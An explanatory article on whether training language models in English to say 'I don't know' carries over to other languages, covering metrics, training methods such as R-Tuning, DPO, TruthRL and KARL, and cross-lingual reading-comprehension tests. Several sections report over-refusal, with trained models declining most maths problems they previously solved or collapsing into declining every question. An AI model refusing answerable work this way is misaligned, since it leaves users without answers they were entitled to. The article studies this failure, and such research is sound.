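# Does training a language model in English to say "I don't know" carry over to other languages?

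## What it means for abstention training to transfer

A large language model generates likely text, and it tends to answer a factual question even when it lacks the fact. Developers can train a model to abstain, or decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". They usually do so by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), pairing questions that the model gets wrong with an admission of ignorance. Most of those examples are in English, but people question the same models in many other languages. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, listed multilingual abstention among the directions that still needed work.

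Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer occurs when a model does a task in a language for which the task-specific training contained no examples. For most tasks, success is easy to define. A model that has learned in English to sort film reviews into good and bad should sort the same reviews the same way in Swahili. Success is harder to define for abstention, because the right response depends on what the model knows, and a model does not know the same things in every language. A model that declined exactly the same questions in Swahili as in English would probably be abstaining incorrectly in at least one of the languages.

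### Why a model can know a fact in English and miss it in Swahili

In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on about 800 questions about the people, places and festivals of 13 countries, asking each question in 13 languages. Several models correctly named Saudi Arabia as Rashed Al Shashai's country when asked in Arabic but failed when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili. Llama-3-70B, the strongest model tested, had a mean error rate of 2.4% when the question was in the language of the country it concerned and 9.9% when it was in another language. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the rates were 4.6% and 25.8%.

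The same study grouped languages by how much text in them the training corpora contain. English, Chinese, French and Japanese were high-resource languages, Swahili, Nepali, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian were low-resource, and Arabic, Greek, Hindi and Russian were in between. Errors generally rose as resources fell, but Swahili and Turkish did about as well as the middle group. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to the Latin script that both languages share with English.

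Models often answer hard questions correctly in some languages but not others. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, 383 obscure questions in 12 languages. The model answered 9 questions correctly in every language, 172 incorrectly in every language, and the remaining 202 correctly in only some languages.

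According to *Paths Not Taken* (2025), models first retrieve a fact through English-centred steps and then convert it into the language of the question in later layers. The model may fail to form the right intermediate answer, or it may form the answer and lose it in the conversion. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) locates the main failure in the conversion. In *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues found both failures. They gave eight models 1,500 true and false claims in eight languages, and compared each model's verdicts with those of a probe, a small classifier trained to read the truth of a claim from the model's internal activations. Slightly more than half of the average gap between English and the other languages came from information that the models did not encode, and the rest from information that they encoded but did not express.

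Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*. They argue that a key cause of the gap is the variability of a model's responses in the language of the question. When they combined several responses to reduce that variability, transfer scores rose by up to 12 points.

All of these may be true at once, but in every case the person who asks in Swahili gets a wrong answer and would have been better off with "I don't know". For abstention, it is therefore useful to define ignorance by the model's behaviour. An *unknown question* is one that has an answer but that the model gets wrong in the language used to ask it. A model's *knowledge boundary* separates the questions it answers correctly from those it does not, and each language has its own boundary.

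Some models can answer more questions correctly in other languages than in English. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected multiple-choice exam questions in 91 languages and tested a range of models on each question in its original language and in English translation. Guessing would score 25%. Most open-weight models did better in English. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, averaged 47.0% in English and 34.7% in the original languages. Most frontier models did better in the original languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 71.2% in English and 79.7% in the original languages, and the gap was widest on facts recorded mainly in local sources. Machine translation into English may account for some of that gap. Even so, if a developer translated an English training set along with its "I don't know" labels, the labels could teach a model to decline questions it can answer in the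 new language, or to attempt questions it can't.

### Honesty, and two kinds of question worth declining

Papers on this kind of training often call its goal honesty, but the word's meaning varies. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) says an honest model should give accurate information, express confidence that matches its accuracy, and be open about its own abilities. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) narrowed honesty to answering what the model knows and admitting what it does not. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) classes openness about the limits of knowledge as "epistemic honesty" and notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of honesty as a whole.

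For abstention, honesty means the narrow sense of admitting what one does not know. Yang and colleagues distinguish this from being correct by imagining a model trained on text that says Abraham Lincoln was the first president of the United States. If asked who the first president was, the model would be honest in answering "Lincoln" because the answer would match what it had learned, even though it would be wrong. In practice, they judge what a model knows by whether its answer is correct, because nobody can directly observe what it has learned. Their method would therefore label this question as unknown to the model.

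An *unanswerable question* is a different thing. Nobody could answer it from what is given, because the passage supplied with it lacks the answer or its premise is false. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested 20 models on questions that were unanswerable or unknowable, and found some ability to recognise them, though well short of the human level. *BeHonest* (2024) treats the two kinds separately, with one test on questions such as whether we are alone in the universe and another on ordinary facts that the particular model does or does not get right. (Safety refusal, declining a request because it is harmful, is a separate behaviour again.)

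The distinction between unanswerable and unknown questions matters more across languages than within one. An unanswerable question remains unanswerable in translation, so a model should decline the same ones in every language, but which unknown questions it should decline depends on what it knows in each language. A model can also decline many unanswerable questions by recognising their type, without being able to tell what it doesn't know. Yang and colleagues noted in 2023 that such questions were already relatively easy for models to identify. Good results on unanswerable questions in Swahili are therefore weak evidence that a model can tell which facts it doesn't know in Swahili.

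Researchers have to test the model to find the unknown questions. Yang and colleagues sample several answers to each question and count it as known if the share of correct answers reaches a threshold. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, count a question as known if the model answered it correctly before abstention training. Researchers would need to repeat either procedure in each language, and the results are likely to be less reliable where data are scarce. Bandarkar and colleagues found that answers vary significantly more from run to run in lower-resource languages.

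### Four outcomes, and an example with 100 questions

Once every question has a label, a response falls into one of four groups. On a known question the model can give a correct answer, or it can decline, which is a *false abstention*. On an unknown question it can decline, which is a correct abstention, or it can give a wrong answer. (Real training sometimes produces another case, a question that the model got right before the training and gets wrong after it. The example below leaves this out.)

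Suppose a developer uses only English examples to train a model to abstain, then asks it the same 100 questions in English and in Swahili. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions | 70 | 40 |
| – correct answers | 66 | 36 |
| – false abstentions | 4 | 4 |
| Unknown questions | 30 | 60 |
| – correct abstentions | 21 | 24 |
| – wrong answers | 9 | 36 |
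| **Abstention rate** (declined, out of all questions) | 25% | 28% |
| **Share of unknown questions declined** | 70% | 40% |
| **False-abstention rate** (declined, out of known questions) | 6% | 10% |
| **Error rate among answers given** | 12% | 50% |
| **Abstain accuracy** (right decisions to answer or decline) | 87% | 60% |

When the model answers instead of saying "I don't know", half of its answers in Swahili are false, compared with about one in eight in English. Counting only how often it says "I don't know" would hide this difference and suggest that the training had transferred almost perfectly.

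The share of abstentions that are correct can also overstate transfer. When the model declines to answer, it is right to do so 84% of the time in English (21 of 25) and 86% of the time in Swahili (24 of 28). But 60 of the 100 Swahili questions were unknown to the model, so even declining at random would be right 60% of the time.

The example also shows why declining the same questions in Swahili as in English would not help. Suppose the model knows in English everything it knows in Swahili. If it declined in Swahili exactly the 25 questions it declined in English, it would answer the other 75 and get between 35 and 39 wrong. That is about as many as the 36 wrong answers in the table, even though the model's behaviour would be perfectly consistent between the two languages.

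*CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) compares methods across languages by abstain accuracy. This is the best single summary in the table, but it counts a false abstention and a wrong answer as equally bad. A useless model that declined every Swahili question would also score 60%. More generally, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that any single score over all questions has to put a value on declining, which plain accuracy counts as an error and the share of wrong answers counts as a success. It proposes comparing error rates at the same *coverage*, the share of questions that the model answers.

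In the example, coverage is 75% in English and 72% in Swahili, so comparing the error rates of 12% and 50% is nearly fair as far as coverage goes. But if the model answered every question, its error rate would be 30% in English and 60% in Swahili. Abstaining lowers the rate by 18 points in English and only 10 in Swahili, and that difference is a better guide to how much was lost in transfer.

Wen and colleagues list sixteen statistical measures of abstention and conclude that no single one captures everything. The same name can also refer to different measures. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) defines "abstention rate" as the share of questions the model declines out of those it should decline. By that definition, the rates in the example would be 70% and 40% instead of 25% and 28%.

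### Habit, threshold and discrimination

When a model trained in English says "I don't know" in Swahili, at least three different things might have carried over.

**The habit of using the phrase** may transfer, making the model more inclined to decline whether or not it knows the answer. If nothing else transferred, its 28 Swahili abstentions would fall on questions at random, about 17 that it doesn't know and 11 that it does, and 60% of its answers would be wrong. The model in the example does somewhat better than that, so more than the habit transferred.

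The habit of abstaining is hard to measure because the result depends on how abstentions are counted. For one model in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for explicit declarations counted 1%. A list of English phrases would do even worse in Swahili, because it would miss "sijui" ("I don't know").

The **abstention threshold** is the level of confidence below which a model declines to answer. An and Xu set it explicitly. They sample ten answers, group those that mean the same, and reward the model for expressing certainty only when the answer belongs to a group of at least five. In most models the threshold is implicit and can't be inferred from the abstention rate. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested open models on short factual questions and found that one instruction made them abstain more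 without making their abstentions follow the threshold stated in the prompt.

Whether one threshold can work in two languages depends on *calibration*, the agreement between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured it for 12 models on questions in nine languages other than English. On widely known facts, the average error was 0.13 when questions were in their original language and 0.06 when they were translated into English.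 On local facts, it was about 0.5 either way. If a model is overconfident in Swahili, a threshold that works in English will let too many wrong answers through, even though the threshold itself has transferred unchanged.

**Discrimination** is the ability to tell known from unknown, or how well a model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. For example, a model that answers 40 of 100 Swahili questions correctly and gives every answer 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

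A model's discrimination can be good in one language and near chance in another. In tests by Ahmad and colleagues, Llama-3B separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic (0.5 is chance). Judging a claim is not quite the same as judging one's own answer, but a model that cannot tell true claims from false ones in Arabic seems unlikely to know when its own Arabic answers are wrong.

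In the 100-question example, the model's discrimination between known and unknown questions must be worse in Swahili than in English, because a shifted threshold alone cannot explain the results. A stricter threshold makes a model decline more questions of both kinds. In English, the model declines 70% of unknown questions and 6% of known ones, so if it became strict enough to decline 10% of the known questions, it would decline at least 70% of the unknown ones. In Swahili, it declines 10% of the known questions but only 40% of the unknown ones.

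This limits how much a developer could fix by making the model more cautious in Swahili. To decline 70% of the unknown questions, as it does in English, the model would have to decline 18 more of them. If its confidence didn't help distinguish right from wrong among the 72 answers it currently gives, it would also lose about 18 of its 36 correct answers.

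## How models are trained in English to say "I don't know"

Developers use three main methods to train a model to say "I don't know". They fine-tune it on examples labelled by whether it can answer the question correctly, train it on pairs of better and worse responses, or score the responses it generates and reinforce the good ones. Each method starts by testing which questions the model answers correctly, and in the studies below all the questions are in English.

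### Refusal-aware instruction tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced this approach, and newer studies still use their method as a baseline. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model every question in a training set and compare each answer with the reference answer.
2. Split the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. After every question, write the correct answer and then the check "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" Complete the check with "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it got it wrong.
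4. Fine-tune the model to predict this text, counting its errors on the answer and the expression of certainty but not on the question.

A model trained this way answers first and then states whether it is sure, and "I am unsure" counts as declining to answer. Later versions of the method often leave out the answer and train the model to reply "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong.

One attempt per question is a rough test of what the model knows, since it may guess right by luck. In a variant of the method, the model answers each question ten times, and the developer measures how much the answers vary using entropy, which is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.3 if all ten differ. The developer then labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "I am unsure". This variant usually ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than the original did, and it doesn't need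 reference answers to label the questions. But it always treats half the questions as unknown, however many the model knows.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that declining is a "meta-skill" that does not depend on the task. When they trained models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, R-Tuning ranked right answers above wrong ones better than ordinary fine-tuning did. When they trained on half the subjects in a dataset and tested on the other half, R-Tuning did better in only four of six comparisons. The trained models also declined 87–99% of unanswerable questions, while the original models declined 2–28%. All of the datasets were in English, so the experiments did not test whether declining carries over to other languages.

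Later results weaken even that claim. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a version of R-Tuning on factual questions and then gave it GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 83.0% of the problems before the training. Afterwards, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. At least 74% of all the problems therefore went from solved to declined, and nearly three quarters of the answers it still gave were wrong. On GSM8K at least, the habit of declining transferred to the new task, but the ability to tell which questions the model could answer did not. An and Xu found that Llama-3-8B correctly answered 68.4% of general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset before R-Tuning on a different dataset, and 26.3% afterwards. Scores on the unanswerable questions alone would not reveal these failures, because a model that declined everything would score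 100%.

### Confidence-targeted preference optimization

Fine-tuning on labels gives the model one good response to each question, while preference optimization gives it two responses and trains it to favour one. *Confidence-targeted* preference optimization is a family of such methods in which the model's confidence determines which response is better.

To build the pairs, a developer might sample ten answers to each question and use the share that agree as the model's confidence. If nine of the ten answers are the same, that answer becomes the preferred response and "I don't know" becomes the rejected one. If the most common answer appears only three times, "I don't know" is preferred and the common answer is rejected. Nine identical answers can still be wrong, and the resulting pair would train the model to repeat its mistake, so a developer who has reference answers should also check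 the sampled answers against them.

The developer can then train on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

and training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. The symbols are as follows:

- x is the question, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one.
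- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to question x.
- π₀(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before the training.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes from the frozen copy. A common choice is 0.1.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
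- log is the natural logarithm.

For example, a model might give scattered answers when asked where a minor poet was born. The preferred response is "I don't know" and the rejected one is "Leeds". The original model gives "I don't know" with probability 0.02 and "Leeds" with probability 0.30. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training then raises the probability of "I don't know" to 0.20 and lowers that of "Leeds" to 0.15, the first ratio becomes 10, with a logarithm of 2.30, and the second becomes 0.5, with a logarithm of −0.69. The difference between the logarithms is 3.00, which becomes 0.30 when multiplied by β. The logistic function of 0.30 is 0.574, so the loss falls to −log 0.574, or 0.55.

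Developers use the confidence estimate only to decide which response in each pair to mark as preferred and which as rejected. A poor estimate can lead them to swap the two, and because the DPO formula does not include confidence, it trains the model just as hard on a swapped pair as on a correct one.

One published method in this family is RLKF (reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback), from 2024. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that uses DPO to train on preferences based on how consistent the model's sampled answers are. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, this training raised Llama-3.1-8B's abstention rate from 6.0% to 30.7%. Wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 40.6% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 38.7% to 28.7%. On multiple-choice science questions, which were not in the training data, wrong answers rose from 18.0% to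 39.9%.

Wei and colleagues also tested DPO, using factual questions from CRAG and supplying retrieved documents with them. Training on a fixed set of pairs barely changed the share of wrong answers, which went from 43.5% to 43.7%. When they instead built new pairs from the updated model after each round, the share fell to 29.5% after three rounds but rose to 33.9% after a fourth. Both teams were proposing rival methods, so they had less reason to get the best results from DPO.

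### Reinforcement learning with three rewards

Preference pairs reflect the model's knowledge and confidence when the developer sampled them, but both change during training. Reinforcement learning instead scores responses the model produces during training.

Wei and colleagues' method, TruthRL, gives a response a reward of +1 if it is correct, 0 if it is "I don't know" and −1 if it is wrong. Another language model grades each response by comparing it with the reference answer. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same question. A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step and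 how far it can move from its starting point.

Suppose a group of eight contains two correct answers, two abstentions and four wrong answers. The mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. A correct answer then has an advantage of 1.51, an abstention 0.30 and a wrong answer −0.90. If the group had four correct answers and two wrong ones, the advantage of abstaining would be −0.30. Abstaining therefore has a positive advantage only when wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

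A simpler reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else cannot teach a model to abstain rather than answer wrongly. In a group of only wrong answers and abstentions, every response gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the difference. When Wei and colleagues tried this reward, abstention almost disappeared.

When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with three rewards and given retrieved documents, its wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without the documents, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, and correct answers from 40.1% to 38.7%. The trained model declined 84.5% of a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly. These results are better evidence than a higher abstention rate alone that the model can distinguish questions it can answer from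 those it can't, because it kept most of its correct answers while declining more of the questions it would have got wrong.

### When answering pays

The size of the rewards sets how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs k points. If the model has probability p of being right, an answer earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

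which is more than the 0 for abstaining when p(1 + k) is more than k, or

p > k / (1 + k).

With k = 1, as in TruthRL, answering has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With k = 3, the model must be more than 75% likely to be right. With k = 0, any chance of being right is enough, so the model should always guess.

A developer can also move the break-even point by changing the reward for abstaining. If an error still loses 1 point and abstaining earns r, answering scores better on average when p is more than (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which put the break-even points at 25%, 50% and 75%. The model declined 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of CRAG questions, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then to 15.8%. The model abstained more as the reward rose, as the formula predicts, but these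 figures don't show whether its actual threshold was near the break-even point.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating the confidence threshold in the question. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if confidence exceeds a target t, and a warning that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Substituting that penalty for k in the formula gives a break-even point of t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9.

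Kalai and colleagues propose these *explicit confidence targets* mainly for benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that admitted ignorance would score lower than an otherwise identical model that guessed. If benchmarks stated a target, a single model could do best at every target by saying "I don't know" more often as the target rose. They call this *behavioral calibration*, and researchers can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different targets.

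A stated threshold gives the model a reason to abstain at the right point, but the model must also estimate its chance of being right accurately. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that stating a threshold in the prompt was not enough to make the models it tested abstain at the right point. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on English questions with stated thresholds and matching rewards. None of their changes to the reinforcement learning produced consistent gains, although each run used only 504 questions.

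A separate selector worked better. It learned to predict whether the original model's answer was correct, and released the answer only if the predicted probability exceeded a threshold. Compared with a filter based on the model's calibrated confidence, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of released answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. On Natural Questions, it scored worse than it would have by declining every question. The selector had learned only from TriviaQA, so even switching to another English dataset made its estimates unreliable.

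### Collapse into constant abstention

Gao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers with +1, abstentions with 0 and wrong answers with −1 can lead a model to stop answering. Early in training, most of the groups of responses that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always has a positive advantage in these groups, so it quickly becomes more common, including on questions the model could have learned to answer. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. In their least stable run, which used 64 questions per training step, the model ended up declining every question.

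Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, reported a similar collapse as they raised the reward for abstaining. Granite-3.3-2B declined no medical exam questions with a reward of −0.5, 7% with −0.25, 78% with 0 and 100% with 0.3. The break-even formula may explain this. The original model was right 46.8% of the time. If it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it should answer everything while the break-even point is below 46.8% and nothing once it is above. That switch would come at a reward of about −0.06, which lies between the two rewards where Granite's rate jumped from 7% to 78%. Qwen-3-4B, which was right 67.5% of the time, declined only 16% with a reward of 0 and 41% with 0.3. These figures are rough because the test had only about 100 questions, but they show that a reward that makes a stronger model usefully cautious can make a weaker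 one stop answering.

To prevent the collapse, KARL adjusts the reward for each response based on the other responses in its group. If at least one response is correct, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer, giving +1 to correct answers and −1 to errors and abstentions. If no response is correct, abstentions get +1 and errors get −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use these rewards and the other half give a point only for correct answers, which encourages the model to keep trying. In the second stage, all the questions use the new rewards, and the model learns to decline questions it still gets wrong.

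The mixture in the first stage affects whether the model can later learn to abstain. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers in that stage, the model stopped abstaining and never recovered, because reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a response the model never produces. Jha and colleagues had the same problem with Granite on open-ended mathematics. The model almost never said "I don't know" at the start, and it never did after reinforcement learning alone.

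The table gives KARL's results on Natural Questions as percentages of all questions. The last two columns are scores calculated from these percentages, with 1 point added for each correct answer and 1 or 3 points subtracted for each wrong one.

| Model and training | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
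| Llama-3.1-8B, +1/0/−1 reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 | −21.5 | −110.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, +1/0/−1 reward | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | 6.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 | 2.1 | −46.3 |

KARL preserves more correct answers with both models, but whether it is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With k = 1, it scores higher than the other method on Llama but lower on Qwen. With k = 3, it scores lower on both, though neither method was trained for that penalty. One reason may be that KARL treats a question as answerable after a single correct answer. If a model is right one time in ten, a group of eight attempts will contain at least one correct answer 57% of the time, and KARL will then penalise abstaining on a question that the model usually gets wrong.

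An and Xu reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, rather than for abstaining. The model earns their *semantic confidence reward* when it marks an answer "sure" and enough of its sampled answers agree, or marks it "unsure" and too few do. Because a model could earn this reward by confidently repeating the same wrong answer, they add a second reward for correct answers.

After training on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-fact questions, Llama-3-8B answered 61.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly with the new method and 26.3% with R-Tuning. R-Tuning had the higher combined score for answering and abstaining on ParaRel (79.0 to 74.3), but the new method had the higher score on TriviaQA (70.8 to 49.5). Scores on the kind of question used in training therefore did not predict which method would transfer better.

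### What ties the methods to English

All of these methods use English questions to determine what the model learns to treat as unknown, so a fact that the model can recall only in Arabic would count as unknown. R-Tuning labels questions as known or unknown before training starts, while TruthRL and KARL keep updating this assessment as the model changes.

The correctness labels depend on English reference answers and on a grader that can recognise them. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a rule-based one, the model gave almost no correct answers and declined about 96% of the questions. If a rule rejects correct answers because of their wording, training favours declining over answering. The same could happen in another language if the grader handled its spellings, word endings or script badly.

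The refusal phrase is also in English. Fine-tuning and DPO directly raise the probability of "I am unsure" or "I don't know", but not of "sijui", the Swahili for "I don't know". If a model does start saying "sijui" more often, the two phrases must share something inside the model. Reinforcement learning can reward different wordings, but only those the model produces, and a model answering English questions is unlikely to produce Swahili refusals.

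Confidence estimates based on repeated sampling could in principle work in any language, but they depend on deciding which answers agree. An and Xu use a separate model trained to detect whether one English sentence implies another, and it might treat two spellings of the same Swahili answer as different answers. The estimate would then understate the first model's confidence. Even if the answers were grouped accurately, the cut-off of five matching answers out of ten would still be one chosen for English.

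The graders, reference answers and sampled groups are used only during training. When someone later asks the model a question in Swahili, training affects the answer only through the changes it made to the model's weights. Those changes may carry over the tendency to say "I don't know" without the ability to tell which questions the model can answer.

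## Tests of trained models on unanswerable questions in other languages

The closest published tests of transfer use a reading comprehension task called *extractive question answering*. A model gets a passage and a question, and must either copy the answer from the passage or mark the question as unanswerable. Researchers train the model on English passages and then test it on passages in other languages.

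SQuAD 2.0 is a common English training set for recognizing unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, built it by adding more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to an existing set. Crowdworkers wrote the new questions to look like answerable ones, so a model has to check whether the passage contains the answer. A system that scored 86% on the original set scored 66% on SQuAD 2.0.

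Learning to answer questions doesn't by itself teach a model to recognize unanswerable ones. In the results for *IDK-MRC* (2022), an Indonesian test set, models trained on the multilingual question set TyDiQA scored extremely low on unanswerable questions. Models trained on Indonesian data that included such questions did better.

Two test sets from 2025 apply the English-only design to questions in one language about passages in another. miXQuAD covers 12 language pairs and MLQA-IDK covers 7. An older test set, M2QA, keeps the question and passage in the same language, which makes it easier to see how a model performs in each language.

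### English training, tested in German, Turkish and Chinese

For *M2QA*, Engländer, Sterz and colleagues (2024) hired native speakers to write 13,500 questions about German, Turkish and Chinese passages from product reviews, news and fiction. Each passage has three answerable questions and two unanswerable ones.

The simplest model was XLM-R, a multilingual model with 270 million parameters, fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0. On answerable questions, the F1 score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the reference answer, from 0 to 100. On unanswerable questions, declining scores 100 and answering scores 0, so the average score on these questions is the percentage that the model declined.

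| Language and model | Answerable questions (F1) | Unanswerable questions declined (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, XLM-R | 35.7 | 59.9 | 45.4 |
| German, XLM-R with English domain tuning | 23.2 | 69.8 | 41.8 |
| German, XLM-R with adapters | 28.2 | 69.4 | 44.7 |
| Turkish, XLM-R | 32.4 | 61.7 | 44.1 |
| Turkish, XLM-R with English domain tuning | 9.7 | 83.1 | 39.1 |
| Turkish, XLM-R with adapters | 11.4 | 91.3 | 43.3 |
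| Any language, declining everything | 0 | 100 | 40.0 |

XLM-R declined about 60% of the unanswerable questions in both German and Turkish. Before fine-tuning, it could neither answer questions nor decline them, so at least the tendency to decline must have carried over from the English examples.

It is much less clear that the model declined the right questions. Engländer and colleagues don't report how many answerable questions it declined, but the maximum can be calculated from their scores. A declined answerable question scores 0 and a perfect answer scores 100, so a Turkish average of 32.4 means that the model attempted at least 32.4% of the answerable questions. It could therefore have declined up to 67.6% of them, more than the 61.7% of unanswerable questions it declined. The true figure is lower if the model also answered some questions wrongly, which it probably did. But these scores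 are compatible with a model that declines Turkish questions at random.

The same calculation gives a better result for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that Engländer and colleagues tested without further fine-tuning. They gave it English instructions to reply "unanswerable" when the passage had no suitable answer. The later of the two versions they tested declined 77.7% of the unanswerable questions in German and at most 54.9% of the answerable ones. In Turkish, the figures were 65.5% and at most 47.4%. GPT-3.5 therefore distinguished the two kinds of question to some extent in both languages. OpenAI has not published the model's training data, so nobody outside the company can say how much of that ability came from English.

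M2QA is also limited as a test of transfer because it has no English questions and its passages are reviews, news and fiction, whereas SQuAD 2.0 uses Wikipedia passages. A low score in Turkish may come from the change of subject matter as well as the change of language.

### More English training, more abstention, fewer answers

Engländer and colleagues tried to address the change of subject matter by first training XLM-R to fill in hidden words in ordinary English text of the relevant kind (books, product reviews or news articles). They then trained it to answer questions using SQuAD 2.0, as before. The extra text contained no examples of when to abstain.

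The training still changed how often the model abstained. In Turkish, the model declined 83.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 61.7%, while its score on answerable questions fell from 32.4 to 9.7. German changed in the same direction, but less. Engländer and colleagues suggest that the model may have forgotten some of what it knew about the other languages. If so, it declined more of the unanswerable Turkish questions because its ability to read Turkish had deteriorated.

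A single overall score can hide this kind of change almost completely. Another set-up used XLM-R with *adapters*, which are small trainable modules. Some of the adapters learned from ordinary text in all the languages, but the one for question answering learned only from SQuAD 2.0. In Turkish, this version declined 91.3% of unanswerable questions and scored 11.4 on answerable ones. Its overall score was 43.3, close to the plain model's 44.1, although a Turkish speaker would get about a third as much use out of its answers. Both versions scored only a few points more than a model that declined everything.

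XLM-R's apparent failure to recognise missing answers in Chinese was largely a failure to handle text without spaces between words. The model had learned a superficial habit from the English examples, returning answers that had a space on either side, and it carried this habit over to Chinese. The Chinese fiction and reviews had no spaces, so the model either declined or returned the whole passage. When Engländer and colleagues used a program to insert spaces between the words, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 32.3% to 70.0% for fiction and from 35.7% to 60.0% for reviews. For news, which already had spaces, the share barely changed (49.3% to 50.5%).

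XLM-R is small and old by current standards, and it extracts answers from a text, whereas a chat model writes its own. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a 2026 model would do. With any model, though, a rise in abstention may come from worse comprehension, and readers can't tell unless the study also reports how many answerable questions the model declined.

### Fine-tuning in 18 languages at once

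Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) do report both in *Knowing When You Don't Know*. Their test set, NoMIRACL, has questions written by native speakers of 18 languages. Each question comes with up to ten Wikipedia passages in the same language. For some questions at least one passage is relevant, and for the others human annotators judged every passage irrelevant. The model must reply "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know".

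They define the *hallucination rate* as the share of questions without a relevant passage to which the model says yes, and the *error rate* as the share of questions with a relevant passage to which it says "I don't know". The error rate corresponds to the false-abstention rate. Both formulas count only replies that fit one of the two options.

Thakur and colleagues then fine-tuned two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on a separate part of the data covering all 18 languages. Because the training included every language, this test does not measure transfer from English. It shows how much the results of one round of abstention training can vary between languages, even when each language has its own examples.

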